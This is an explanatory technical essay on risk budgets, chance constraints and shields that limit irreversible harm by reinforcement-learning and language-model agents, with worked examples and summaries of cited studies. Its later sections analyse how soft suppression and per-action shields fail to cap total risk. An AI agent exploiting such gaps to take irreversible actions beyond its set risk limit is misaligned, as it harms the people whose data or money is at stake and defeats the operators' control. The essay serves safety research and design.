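# Risk budgets and chance constraints for irreversible actions

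## What counts as an irreversible action, and what a risk budget limits

An action is irreversible if no available sequence of later actions can repair the loss it causes, or if every such repair would be unacceptably expensive or harmful. Fleets of language-model agents now take such actions when they move money, deploy code, delete data and disclose information, as *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) points out. An agent that acts thousands of times can hardly avoid all irreversible actions, and it can seldom be sure that a given one will turn out well. A risk budget limits the total probability of irreversible harm over a stated run, period or set of agents. Whoever is responsible for the agent sets this limit in advance, and the agent must keep within it.

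### Degrees of irreversibility

Few actions are strictly impossible to undo, so in practice the definition depends on what "acceptable cost" means. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) defines an action as reversible within k if, for every possible outcome, returning to the state before the action costs at most k. In the paper's example, a shopping agent can undo putting an item in the basket at a cost of one unit. Once the agent has placed an order and the item has shipped, it must send the item back for 10 units, search again for 1 and add the item to the basket again for 1, which makes 12. That is the minimum, because the item may sell out before the agent can add it, forcing another search, and nothing limits how often this happens, so the worst-case cost is unbounded. The paper suggests that an agent may need human approval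 for any action without an acceptable bound on its worst-case recovery cost.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts the actions of language-model agents along similar lines. Some leave the world unchanged, such as reading a file. Some have an exact inverse, such as renaming a file. Others can only be compensated for, with some loss that no algorithm can avoid once the agent has acted. Cancelling a booking for a fee would be an example. The rest cannot be compensated for at all, such as sending a password to a stranger. The boundary that matters for a risk budget lies somewhere among the compensable actions, and placing it requires a judgement about how much loss the people affected would accept.

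An irreversible action can be harmless. For example, nobody can recall a correct payment to the right supplier. A risk budget limits the probability of a harm event, which is an irreversible outcome that someone specified beforehand, such as the loss of the only copy of a customer's records. An outcome that nobody specified uses none of the budget, however bad it is.

### Why learning afterwards does not help

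The usual mathematical setting for these questions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of moving to each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to each choice. A policy is a rule for choosing an action, or the probability of each action, given the state or the history so far. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a good policy from experience, largely by trying actions and observing the rewards.

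Learning by trial and error works if the agent can recover from its mistakes. The guarantees for most methods of exploring an unknown MDP assume ergodicity, which means that any state can be reached from any other by following some policy. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) explain this as the assumption that any mistake can eventually be recovered from, and argue that most physical systems don't satisfy it. For example, a robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly cannot get itself back into the air.

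Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce the problem to a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell which is which, so no learning rule can guarantee a good result without further assumptions or outside help. Plaut and colleagues note that a self-driving car, for example, cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly later. Some common performance measures hide this kind of failure because they judge the agent only by how well it does from its current state. An agent stuck with the low reward scores perfectly on them, since all its remaining actions are equally bad.

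Economists studying land use reached a related conclusion in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, which uses the example of a ring road through the public forests around Paris, showed that a planner who replaces uncertain future benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if the planner is not risk-averse. This is because the averages leave out the value of waiting, which keeps both options open. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. Let X be the later value of the land if preserved and Y its later value if built on. A planner who waits until the facts are in can expect E[max(X, Y)], which is never less than max(E[X], E[Y]), the most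 a planner who decides now can expect. The difference is the option value. It is zero when no new information is coming, since, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* chapter notes, delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved.

Moldovan and Abbeel argue that forbidding any risk of irreversible harm is too restrictive for most environments, because there is nearly always some tiny chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break the system. They instead require the agent to keep, with at least a stated probability, the ability to return to its starting state. They also show why a list of dangerous actions can't define safety. In one of their small MDPs, two policies take the same first action from the same state, but one meets a safety level of 80% and the other is certain to end in a state the agent can't leave. Because the risk depends on the whole policy, a limit on risk has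 to apply to the whole policy.

### Three limits that are easy to confuse

*A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (Khonji, 2023) uses "risk budget" to mean a ceiling on the probability of failure over the whole planning horizon, which is the sense that matters most here. In one of its examples, a rover must do as much science as it can while keeping its chance of driving off a cliff below the ceiling. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler use a budget of money instead. Software outside the agents' control charges each action for the loss likely to remain after refunds and repairs, and blocks any action that would take the total past a limit. In their example, the limit is 250,000 dollars per trading day for fifty purchasing agents. This kind of budget adds up losses of different sizes, whereas Khonji's limits how likely one specified event is to happen at all.

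Three different constraints on the probability of harm or the average harm have similar names. In a run of T steps, let $H_t$ be the event that harm occurs at step t.

**A limit on each step's risk** requires

$$\Pr(H_t) \le \delta \quad \text{for every step } t.$$

A limit δ on the chance of harm at each step is easy to check, but you can't judge the risk of a whole run from it alone. If δ is 1% and there are ten independent steps, the chance of at least one harm can reach 9.6%. Control engineers still favour per-step limits for systems that run indefinitely. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) explain in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* that, under mild assumptions, the probability of staying safe forever is zero, so no policy could meet a limit on the risk over an endless run. For finite runs, they consider a guarantee on the entire trajectory more meaningful.

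**A limit on expected total cost** assigns a cost c to each state and action and requires

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, rank this form of constraint among the most popular in their field. It is popular largely for convenience, because costs add up over steps just as rewards do, so the methods that handle reward also handle cost. An MDP with such a limit is called a constrained MDP.

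A policy can meet a limit on average loss and still cause frequent disasters. Suppose an agent manages an account, and the owner limits the expected loss to 100 dollars per run. One policy pays 100 dollars in fees every run. Another loses nothing in nine runs out of ten, but loses 1,000 dollars in the tenth, which wipes out the account for good. Both have an expected loss of exactly 100 dollars, so both meet the limit. Lu and Yi (2026) warn in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* that limits on expected cost may fail to control rare, very costly runs. Tightening the limit to 10 dollars would cap the chance of ruin at 1%, since any higher chance of losing 1,000 dollars would by itself push the expected loss above 10 dollars. But it would also rule out the policy with the fees, which never causes ruin.

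To fix this, Lu and Yi constrain the probability of a high total directly. If the owner requires the loss to be at most 500 dollars in at least 99% of runs, the policy with the fees passes and the ruinous one fails.

**A joint chance constraint** applies the same idea to the harm event itself, over the whole run:

$$\Pr(H_1 \cup H_2 \cup \dots \cup H_T) \le \Delta.$$

The symbol ∪ means "or", so the left-hand side is the probability that harm occurs in at least one step. A chance constraint is any requirement that a condition hold with at least a stated probability. Here the condition is that the run passes without harm, and the stated probability is 1 − Δ, where Δ is the risk budget. The formula doesn't restrict how the agent spreads the risk over the steps, so the agent may use nearly all of Δ on one valuable but risky action and take no risks elsewhere. A limit of δ on each step would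 rule out that action if its risk exceeded δ.

### The union bound

The joint constraint is the hardest of the three to work with, because the steps no longer separate. The standard bridge between the risk of single steps and the risk of the run is the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality:

$$\Pr(H_1 \cup \dots \cup H_T) \le \Pr(H_1) + \dots + \Pr(H_T).$$

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. The sum equals that probability if no two of the events can happen together, and can far exceed it if they tend to coincide. For example, ten steps with a 1% risk each have a summed risk of 10%, but if the steps fail only when one faulty component makes them all fail together, the probability that anything goes wrong is 1%.

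Wachi and his co-authors use the bound to connect the joint constraint with expected cost. If every unsafe step costs 1 and every other step costs nothing, the expected total cost is the expected number of unsafe steps, which is the sum on the right-hand side of the bound. Keeping that number below Δ therefore keeps the probability of harm below Δ too. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a version of the same construction for robots, with the caveat that the implication holds in only one direction. For example, if a machine has a 1% chance of breaking at the first of 100 steps and then stays broken, the probability of a breakdown is 1%, but the expected number of broken steps is 1, a hundred times the budget. This can be fixed by assigning a cost only to the step at which the machine breaks, instead of to every step it spends broken. If an event can happen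 only once, its expected number of occurrences equals its probability.

Whether an expected-cost limit protects against irreversible harm depends on what the cost measures. If it counts harm events, the limit also limits the probability of harm, though sometimes overcautiously. A limit on expected dollars lost, or on some general measure of damage, restricts only the average and may allow a 10% chance of ruin.

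### A hundred tasks

A small example makes it possible to compare methods on the same numbers. An agent has 100 independent tasks; one might think of old databases that it has to clear away. For each task it can choose a quick action, such as deleting at once, or a slow one, such as making and checking a copy first. The quick action is worth 1 unit more than the slow one. The slow action is safe. The quick action causes irreversible harm with a small probability that differs between tasks:

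| Tasks | Chance of harm from each quick action | Summed over the group |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.0001 | 0.008 |
| 18 | 0.001 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.040 |
| **100** | | **0.066** |

The harm event occurs if there is irreversible harm in at least one task, and the risk budget limits its probability to 1% over the whole run. The agent knows the probabilities exactly, which is a generous assumption.

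If the agent always takes the slow action, it runs no risk and gains nothing over the slow baseline. If it always takes the quick one, it gains 100 units, and since the tasks are independent the chance of harm is

$$1 - 0.9999^{80} \times 0.999^{18} \times 0.98^{2} \approx 0.064.$$

That is 6.4%, or about one run in sixteen, against a budget of one in a hundred. The union bound gives 6.6%, which is slightly higher because it counts a run with two harms twice. The two worst tasks contribute 4.0 of those 6.6 percentage points but only 2 of the 100 units of gain. Avoiding those two is not enough, because the other 98 quick actions still have a summed risk of 2.6%, well over the 1% budget.

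Three broad methods can reduce the risk. Soft suppression makes the agent less likely to choose actions with higher estimated risk, but does not rule any out. A hard shield checks each action the agent proposes and replaces any it does not allow. Chance-constrained optimisation looks for the policy with the highest expected gain among those that keep the probability of harm over the whole run within the budget.

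## Soft suppression: making risky actions less likely

Soft suppression shifts some probability in an agent's existing policy from riskier actions to safer ones. The agent then samples its action from the adjusted probabilities.

One reason to use soft suppression is that most risk estimates are rough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a game character whose sensors report a 60% chance of fire on one side and a 40% chance on another. A component that blocks dangerous moves has to round these to "fire" and "no fire", and then treats the second move as perfectly safe. If the readings shift to 49% and 51%, both classifications reverse. Under soft suppression, a small change in the estimate makes only a small change in behaviour, and no cut-off is needed. The agent can also still occasionally take an action that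 seems risky, so it may discover that the estimate was wrong, which it could never do if the action were permanently blocked. The adjusted action probabilities also vary smoothly with the agent's parameters, so gradient methods, which improve a policy through many small adjustments, can train the agent with the suppression in place.

### Weighting actions by their chance of being safe

Yang and colleagues call their method a probabilistic logic shield, though it rules out an action only if the action is certain to be unsafe. Let π(a) be the probability that the agent's policy gives to action a in the current state, and let S(a) be the estimated probability that a is safe there. The new policy multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

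$$\pi^{+}(a) = \frac{\pi(a)\,S(a)}{\sum_b \pi(b)\,S(b)}.$$

By Bayes' rule, this is the probability that the agent chose a, given that its choice turned out to be safe. One could get the same result by drawing an action, simulating its outcome, and repeating until the outcome is safe.

The estimates S(a) come from a short program of logical rules with probabilities attached. In one of the paper's examples, a neural network estimates an 80% chance that there is an obstacle in front of a car, and a rule gives a 90% chance of a crash if the car accelerates into an obstacle. The chance of a crash from accelerating is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, so S is 0.28. Suppose the only alternative is braking, which is certainly safe, and the agent was equally likely to do either. The shield then cuts the probability of accelerating from 50% to about 22%, and the chance of a safe step rises from 64% to 84%.

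Yang and colleagues prove that this chance can never fall. A slightly more exact version of the argument also shows how much it rises. Write E for an average over actions drawn from the original policy, whose chance of acting safely is E[S]. Under the new policy the chance is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[S^2]}{\mathbb{E}[S]} = \mathbb{E}[S] + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(S)}{\mathbb{E}[S]}.$$

A variance is never negative, so the second term never makes the policy less safe. But it is tiny when the available actions have similar chances of being safe, and zero when the chances are equal, however dangerous the actions are. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chatterji and Acar (2024) extend the method to several agents and acknowledge this limit. They guarantee that the adjusted policies are at least as safe as the original ones in expectation, but not that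 they reach any particular level of safety at any step.

The advantage is greater in training. Yang and colleagues compare their method with a rejection shield, which discards unsafe proposals and has the agent draw again. Training with a rejection shield usually updates the original policy as if it had produced the actions, although they came from the filtered policy. This mismatch can leave the agent with a poor policy even if the shield's information is perfect. Yang and colleagues instead compute gradients through the adjusted policy, and prove that training converges to an optimal policy if the safety information is perfect in every state. They also add a penalty for unsafe policies, because when safety is uncertain, an agent trained on reward alone may still learn to prefer a risky, high-reward action.

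Yang and colleagues tested this in two versions each of three simple games: collecting stars among fixed fires, collecting stars while fires chase the agent, and driving round a track without touching the grass. They report that, with perfect sensors, their agent committed 50.2% fewer safety violations than an agent with no safety mechanism and 25.7% fewer than one with a rejection shield, and earned slightly more reward than either. With sensors that were a little over 99% accurate, the reductions were 51.3% and 24.5%. In the driving game, the rejection shield did worse than no shield. The sensors detected nearby grass but not the car's momentum, and Yang and colleagues argue that an agent with such incomplete information has to be able to act a little unsafely in order to learn.

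That is a good argument for soft suppression in a game, where the agent can start again. In the harder version of the game with moving fires, the agent with soft suppression still broke the safety rule about 8,700 times during training, compared with about 12,300 times without it. That many violations would be unacceptable for an agent learning to handle the only copies of customer records.

### Weighting actions by predicted overspend

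Yang's rule depends only on how risky an action is, not on how much risk the agent has already run. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) uses a budget for agents that adapt to a new task by conditioning on a record of their earlier attempts, without further training. The budget applies to the total cost of each attempt, or episode, where a cost might be stepping on a hazard. It limits expected cost, not the probability of a harm event.

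At each step the method subtracts the costs so far from the budget, which leaves a remainder B. Four learned estimators predict the total future cost of taking action a, and the method uses the highest of the four predictions, Q(a), to make underestimates less likely. The overspend is the amount by which this prediction exceeds the remainder, and the weight falls exponentially with it:

$$\text{overspend}(a) = \max(0,\; Q(a) - B), \qquad \pi_{\text{soft}}(a) \propto \pi(a)\,e^{-\text{overspend}(a)}.$$

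The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling to sum to 1. An action that fits the remaining budget keeps its full weight. An action predicted to exceed it by 1 unit keeps 37% of its weight, and one predicted to exceed it by 3 units keeps 5%. If the agent has a continuous range of actions, such as motor forces, the method draws eight candidates from the original policy and applies the exponential weights to them.

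The exponential form is less arbitrary than it looks. Suppose one wants a new policy μ that scores well on some function f but stays close to the original policy π. A standard measure of how far apart two policies are is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, which is zero only if they are identical. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) contains a short proof that the problem

$$\max_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi)$$

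has exactly one solution, which is proportional to π(a) exp(βf(a)). The proof rewrites the objective as a constant minus 1/β times the divergence between μ and that solution, so any other choice scores lower. With f equal to minus the overspend and β = 1, the solution is Kwon's rule. With f equal to the logarithm of S and β = 1, it is Yang's. Both rules are therefore the best available compromise between avoiding risk and leaving the agent's behaviour alone, at a particular exchange rate between the two. The exchange rate has nothing to do with any limit on total risk.

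Kwon and colleagues tested their method on five simulated tasks, starting from an agent already trained to be cautious. In a grid world where the agent can't see the goal or the hazards, average return rose from 0.62 to 0.90 and average cost fell from 1.66 to 0.87. On a four-legged walking task, return rose by 31% and cost fell by 74%. Two navigation robots at first had higher costs with the method than without it, but 20–25% lower costs after one or two episodes. On the last task, a running robot called HalfCheetah, cost fell by 81% but return also fell by 39%.

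The same paper compares the soft rule with a hard one, which uses the same predictions but considers only actions that fit the budget. If none fit, it takes the action with the lowest predicted cost. The two rules performed similarly on most tasks. In the grid world, the hard rule had a slightly lower cost and a slightly lower return. On HalfCheetah, it had a higher return than the soft rule but also a higher cost, so blocking actions outright did not make the agent safer there. Kwon and colleagues link this to prediction errors, which were larger on HalfCheetah than on the other four tasks. A small error can move an action across the hard rule's threshold, but it only slightly changes the action's weight under the soft rule.

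One reason for the similar results is that agents using the soft rule seldom took actions that failed the budget test. Before the budget ran out, they did so in 0.9% of decisions in the grid world, 0.2% and 0.4% for the navigation robots, and 2.7% for the walking robot. The rate was 22.5% for HalfCheetah, but none of the eight candidate actions passed in about a fifth of its decisions, which accounts for most of those failures. The test also allowed some predicted costs above the remaining budget, because the method first multiplied that budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the task.

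Average cost stayed within the budget at most of the levels tested, which is encouraging for harms that can be tolerated a few times. Unfortunately, the exceptions were budgets near zero, where even a small prediction error can cause a violation, and limits on irreversible harm are usually in that range.

### Judging whole behaviours instead of single steps

An action can be safe in itself and still lead to a dangerous situation. Yang and colleagues could extend their rules to cover more steps ahead, and in the game with moving fires, going from one step to three cut violations by about 30%. But the time needed to evaluate the rules grew exponentially, from 0.01 seconds with one step of look-ahead to 0.66 seconds with three and 27 seconds with four.

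Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, avoid this by applying the weights to longer behaviours, which reinforcement learning calls options. An example is driving to the next junction on the left. If an option runs for T steps, they define its safety as the expected product of the safety of each step:

$$S(o) = \mathbb{E}\big[S(a_1) \times S(a_2) \times \dots \times S(a_T)\big].$$

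The product is the chance that every step is safe, assuming that the steps fail independently once the path is fixed. An option with 100 steps that are each 99.9% safe is only about 90% safe overall, so its weight falls noticeably even though each step carries little risk. Computing this exactly would require a full model of the environment, so Ascari and colleagues instead train an estimator from experience. It estimates an option's safety from the current state by multiplying the safety of the next step by the estimated safety of the rest of the option. The agent then chooses among options using Yang's formula.

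Option shielding was tested in a simulated city where the agent has to reach a goal without hitting pedestrians. On one map, the agent had a 30% chance at each step of being forced to repeat its last move, so it had to turn away from pedestrians well in advance. Option shielding led to 98% fewer violations on this map than suppressing single steps when the estimator was trained beforehand, and 75% fewer when it learned along with the agent. On a larger map with a no-go zone, training the estimator beforehand brought violations close to zero. The tests assumed correct safety rules, noise-free sensors and a ready-made set of options.

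Option shielding makes the risk estimate far better, but the weight still enters in the same way, as a multiplier on relative odds.

### Suppression in the hundred tasks

In the example of the hundred tasks, suppose the agent's original policy picks the quick action in 90% of cases, whatever the risk. The agent then gains 90 units on average, and the chance of irreversible harm over the run is 5.80%, against a budget of 1%.

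Yang's rule multiplies the weight of the quick action by 1 − p, where p is its chance of harm. For the two worst tasks, p is 0.02, so the odds for the quick action fall from 9:1 to 8.82:1, and the agent still takes it 89.8% of the time. The change is smaller for the other tasks. The chance of harm over the whole run falls from 5.80% to 5.79%.

Yang's rule raises the chance that a single choice is safe by roughly 0.09p², because the variance depends on the square of the difference in risk. The improvement is about 0.047 when p is 0.72, as for the accelerating car, but only about 0.00000009 when p is 0.001. The rule is therefore weakest for actions with a small chance of disaster, which matter most over a long run.

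Judging the run as a single option does not help much either. Suppose the agent decides once, with a 90% inclination to be quick throughout. Being quick throughout is 93.6% safe, so the rule lowers the chance of that choice only from 90% to 89.4%, and the overall chance of harm only from 5.78% to 5.74%.

A steeper weight has more effect. The table uses exp(−κp), where κ sets the steepness. Yang's rule corresponds almost exactly to κ = 1, since 1 − p and exp(−p) are nearly equal for small p.

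| Weight on the quick action | Taken when p = 0.0001 | Taken when p = 0.001 | Taken when p = 0.02 | Average gain | Chance of harm over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90.0 | 5.80% |
| 1 − p | 90% | 90% | 89.8% | 90.0 | 5.79% |
| exp(−100p) | 90% | 89% | 55% | 89.1 | 4.43% |
| exp(−1,000p) | 89% | 77% | almost never | 85.1 | 2.07% |
| exp(−3,800p) | 86% | 17% | almost never | 71.8 | 0.99% |

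The agent meets the budget only once κ is near 3,800, and by then much of the original case for soft suppression no longer holds. The weight on the two worst quick actions is about 10⁻³³, which effectively blocks them. The rule also becomes sensitive to errors in the risk estimates. If the estimate for one of the 0.1% tasks is twice what it should be, the agent takes the quick action there 0.5% of the time instead of 17%.

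The value κ = 3,800 is also specific to this example. With 200 tasks in the same proportions, the same κ gives a 1.96% chance of harm, and getting back to 1% requires a κ of about 16,700. The right value depends on the agent too. If further training made it choose the quick action 99.9% of the time before suppression, κ = 3,800 would allow a 2.5% chance of harm on the original hundred tasks. Training will tend to push an agent in that direction if it rewards the gain from being quick and does not penalise the risk heavily enough.

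Suppression fixes how likely one action is relative to another at each choice, but a risk budget limits total risk across all choices. That total also depends on how many choices there are, what the alternatives are and how strongly the agent favours risky actions, and no fixed set of weights can account for all of these.

### Weights that depend on the remaining budget

The weights in soft suppression need not be fixed. Kwon and colleagues use weights that depend on how much of the budget is left, and in a separate grid-world comparison they tested this rule against one that penalises predicted cost regardless of the budget. At the standard steepness, the budget-aware rule had a return of 0.77, against 0.63 for the other, and a slightly lower cost. Neither rule was better at every steepness, but the budget-aware one has the advantage of leaving the agent alone while plenty of the budget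 remains.

Its guarantee is fairly weak. Kwon and colleagues prove that if at least one action at the start has a predicted cost within the budget, the total cost by the end of the episode can exceed the budget by at most the sum, over all steps, of three quantities. Two of them measure errors in the learned predictions. The third is the difference between the predicted cost of the action the agent took and the lowest predicted cost among the available actions, and it would remain even if every prediction were perfect. The proof does not show that this sum is small, and Kwon and colleagues state that the analysis "does not certify closed-loop safety".

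Applying the rule to irreversible harm raises two further difficulties. The first is the choice of units. If the harm event has a cost of 1, Q is a probability, and choosing the quick action over the slow one adds at most p to the overspend. In the hundred tasks, the odds of the quick action would never fall by more than 2%, even with the budget exhausted. Assigning the harm event a cost of 3,800 would fix this, but choosing that number raises the same problem as choosing κ.

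The other difficulty is that Kwon's method subtracts costs from the budget only after they occur. An agent that has already taken a 0.9% risk of irreversible harm and been lucky would still have its full 1% budget. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same problem, because it makes the weights steeper only after an episode has gone over budget, when the harm has already been done. The paper proves that steeper weights never raise the expected predicted cost when the agent's history is held fixed, but notes that this does not guarantee that the agent will meet the budget.

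A sounder method is to deduct each risk from the budget as the agent takes it, whether or not harm follows. If the agent takes a quick action with probability q and the action's chance of harm is p, the deduction is q × p. The deductions can never add up to more than the budget if the agent always keeps q low enough that each one is at most half of what remains. By the union bound, the chance of harm over the run then stays within the budget, provided the estimates of p are right. Every quick action also remains possible, though perhaps with a tiny probability. Soft suppression is therefore compatible with a guarantee, but the guarantee comes from the running total and the cap on each deduction. With both in place, the rule is a simple way of satisfying a chance constraint, though halving is usually a poor way to divide the budget because it favours whichever tasks come first.

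*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for adjusting a robot's policy so that it is guaranteed to satisfy a formal specification. For actions that the robot must eventually stop taking, the method subtracts a fixed amount of probability after each use and sets the probability to zero once it falls below a threshold. Actions that would make the specification impossible to satisfy have their probability set to zero from the start.

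## Hard shields: blocking actions before they are taken

Soft suppression with fixed weights can't limit total risk, partly because an agent that favours a risky action strongly enough will still take it. A hard shield prevents the agent from taking a blocked action, however strongly the agent favours it.

### Zero tolerance

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put a shield. A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of safe actions to choose from at each step, while one placed after the agent overrides unsafe choices. In the second arrangement, the agent needs no information about the shield and can be a finished system whose inner workings are unknown. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, in which case the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

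Building a shield requires a formal statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of the environment that includes everything the real environment might do. Neither depends on the agent, so engineers can check the shield separately and keep it when they retrain or replace the agent.

One of the paper's examples is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. While the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds, so the shield has to act well before the tank overflows. It forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the next three seconds could add 6 litres.

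Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent using their shield never causes the specified harm if the model is right. They also prove that the shield has the greatest possible permissiveness, which is the share of an agent's safe behaviour that a shield leaves unchanged. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits both the model and everything observed so far, the action would create a chance of harm that no later behaviour could remove.

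Both guarantees also hold during training, when an unshielded agent would have to cause disasters to learn to avoid them. In one test, where an agent learned to drive a simulated car around a block, the shielded agent never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end. The main drawback is that an agent trained this way may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, since the shield makes proposing them harmless, and the shield then has to stay in place after training.

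### Computing which actions are safe

Building a zero-tolerance shield requires knowing which outcomes are possible, but not how likely they are. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) explains how to find the safe actions by working backwards from the harm. The method starts with the set of states in which the harm has occurred, then adds every state in which all of the agent's actions could lead into the set. It repeats this step until there are no more states to add. In every state outside the final set, at least one action is certain to keep the agent outside it, and the shield allows all such actions.

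If some risk is acceptable, the probabilities matter too. Let $V_h(s)$ be the lowest chance of harm within the next h steps that any policy could achieve from state s. It is 1 if the harm has already occurred. Otherwise $V_0(s) = 0$, and for longer horizons

$$Q_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{h-1}(s'), \qquad V_h(s) = \min_a Q_h(s,a).$$

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Q is the chance of harm if the agent takes action a now and then acts as safely as possible. For example, suppose that if a delivery drone next to a building flies north, there is a 5% chance that the wind will push it into the building and a 95% chance that it will reach a square from which the lowest achievable risk is 2%. The Q value of flying north is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.9%.

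The time this calculation takes is proportional to the number of states, actions and steps. The number of states can be enormous, but the model can leave out everything that does not affect safety. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues built a shield for the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2020). Leaving out the dots, which affect the score but not the danger, reduced the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². That was still too many to process at once, so Jansen and colleagues looked only ten steps ahead and computed the shield piece by piece. The results depend on the accuracy of the model's probabilities, which may come from limited data.

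### Limits on each action

The obvious way to allow some risk is to accept an action if its Q value is at most some limit ε. Koenighofer and colleagues tried this with a simulated drone that had to deliver a package among buildings, where the wind had a 5% chance of displacing it at each step. They used limits of 0%, 3% and 5% over a horizon of 20 steps. Lower limits led to fewer crashes during training. With a limit of 3% or 5%, the agent could fly between the buildings, and it learned faster and earned more than with a limit of 0% or no shield.

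Jansen and colleagues use a relative limit instead. Their δ-shield allows an action if

$$\delta \cdot Q(s,a) \le V(s),$$

where δ is between 0 and 1. If δ is 1, the shield allows only the safest action. If δ is 0.5, it also allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest, and if δ is 0 it allows everything. The advantage over a fixed limit is that the safest action always passes, even in a state where every action is dangerous.

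In the smallest Pac-Man maze, which had one ghost, the δ-shield raised the agent's win rate during training from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts, the rate rose only from 1% to 7%, and with four the agent never won, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to stop the ghosts from surrounding it. Jansen and colleagues also suggest loosening the shield whenever the agent stops making progress. That may be sensible in Pac-Man, but a lack of progress is a poor reason to accept a higher risk of irreversible harm.

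Neither kind of limit controls the total risk. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show this with an agent that faces two choices in a row. Each time, it can take a safe action or one with a 10% chance of harm. Afterwards it faces a further 10% chance of harm that it can't avoid. The limit for the whole run is 20%. If the agent takes one of the risky actions, the chance of harm is

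$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19,$$

which is within the limit. If it takes both, the chance is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271, which is not. But at each choice, the risky action has a Q value of 19%, against 10% for the safe one. A fixed limit of 20% therefore allows both risky actions, and so does a δ-shield with δ = 0.5.

The fault is that Q is defined on the assumption that the agent will act as safely as possible after the current step, but the shield does not enforce this. At the next step, the shield allows another risk on the same assumption. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make harm likely despite the shield. They note that assuming the worst about all later choices would give a real guarantee but might leave the agent with no allowed action.

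Koenighofer and colleagues give the example of an agent that can take a risky action at most once in four steps without exceeding its limit. A shield could record whether the agent has taken the action and block any repeat. They decide against this, partly because it would restrict the agent for risks it has already survived. They accept that their own shield would allow the risky action at every step and so would not enforce the limit.

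Their objection to counting past risks is misplaced when the budget covers the whole run. If risks that turned out harmless are not counted, an agent can keep taking risks until one of them causes the harm. Kwon's rule has the same problem, because it subtracts costs only after they occur.

### Why a safe shield must block some safe policies

At zero tolerance, a shield can keep every agent within the risk limit and also leave every safe policy alone. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can do both, even if it keeps track of past risks.

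Their proof uses an MDP with five states, which we can illustrate with two servers, each holding the only copy of some records. A coin toss sends an agent to server A or server B, where it can wipe the disk, which certainly destroys the records, or leave it alone, which is certainly safe. The five states are the start, server A, server B, "records lost" and "records safe". The limit on the chance of losing records is 50%.

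An agent that would wipe only one of the two servers, A or B, has a 50% chance of causing harm, so its policy is safe by this standard. An agent that would wipe whichever server it reached is certain to cause harm, so its policy is unsafe.

Now suppose an agent has arrived at A and proposes to wipe it. The shield can either block this or allow it.

- **If the shield blocks it,** it also blocks the agent that would wipe only A. That agent has done and proposed exactly the same things so far, so the shield can't distinguish it from the agent that would wipe either server. The shield has therefore interfered with a safe policy.
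- **If the shield allows it,** it must block wiping at B, or else the agent that would wipe either server would cause harm with certainty. But it then also blocks the agent that would wipe only B, whose policy is safe.

Either way, the shield fails to provide one of the two guarantees, because the limit applies to everything the agent might do across all possible runs, and the shield observes only one run. When the agent is at A, the shield cannot determine what the agent would have done at B.

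The same argument works for other limits if some of the risk is outside the agent's control. For a limit of 1%, suppose the records are lost immediately in 0.5% of runs, the agent reaches A in 0.5% and B in another 0.5%, and nothing happens in the remaining 98.5%. Wiping one server brings the total risk to exactly 1%, and wiping both brings it to 1.5%.

The problem disappears when the risk limit is zero. The policy must then avoid the harmful action on every path, so whether an action is acceptable on one path does not depend on what the agent would do on the others.

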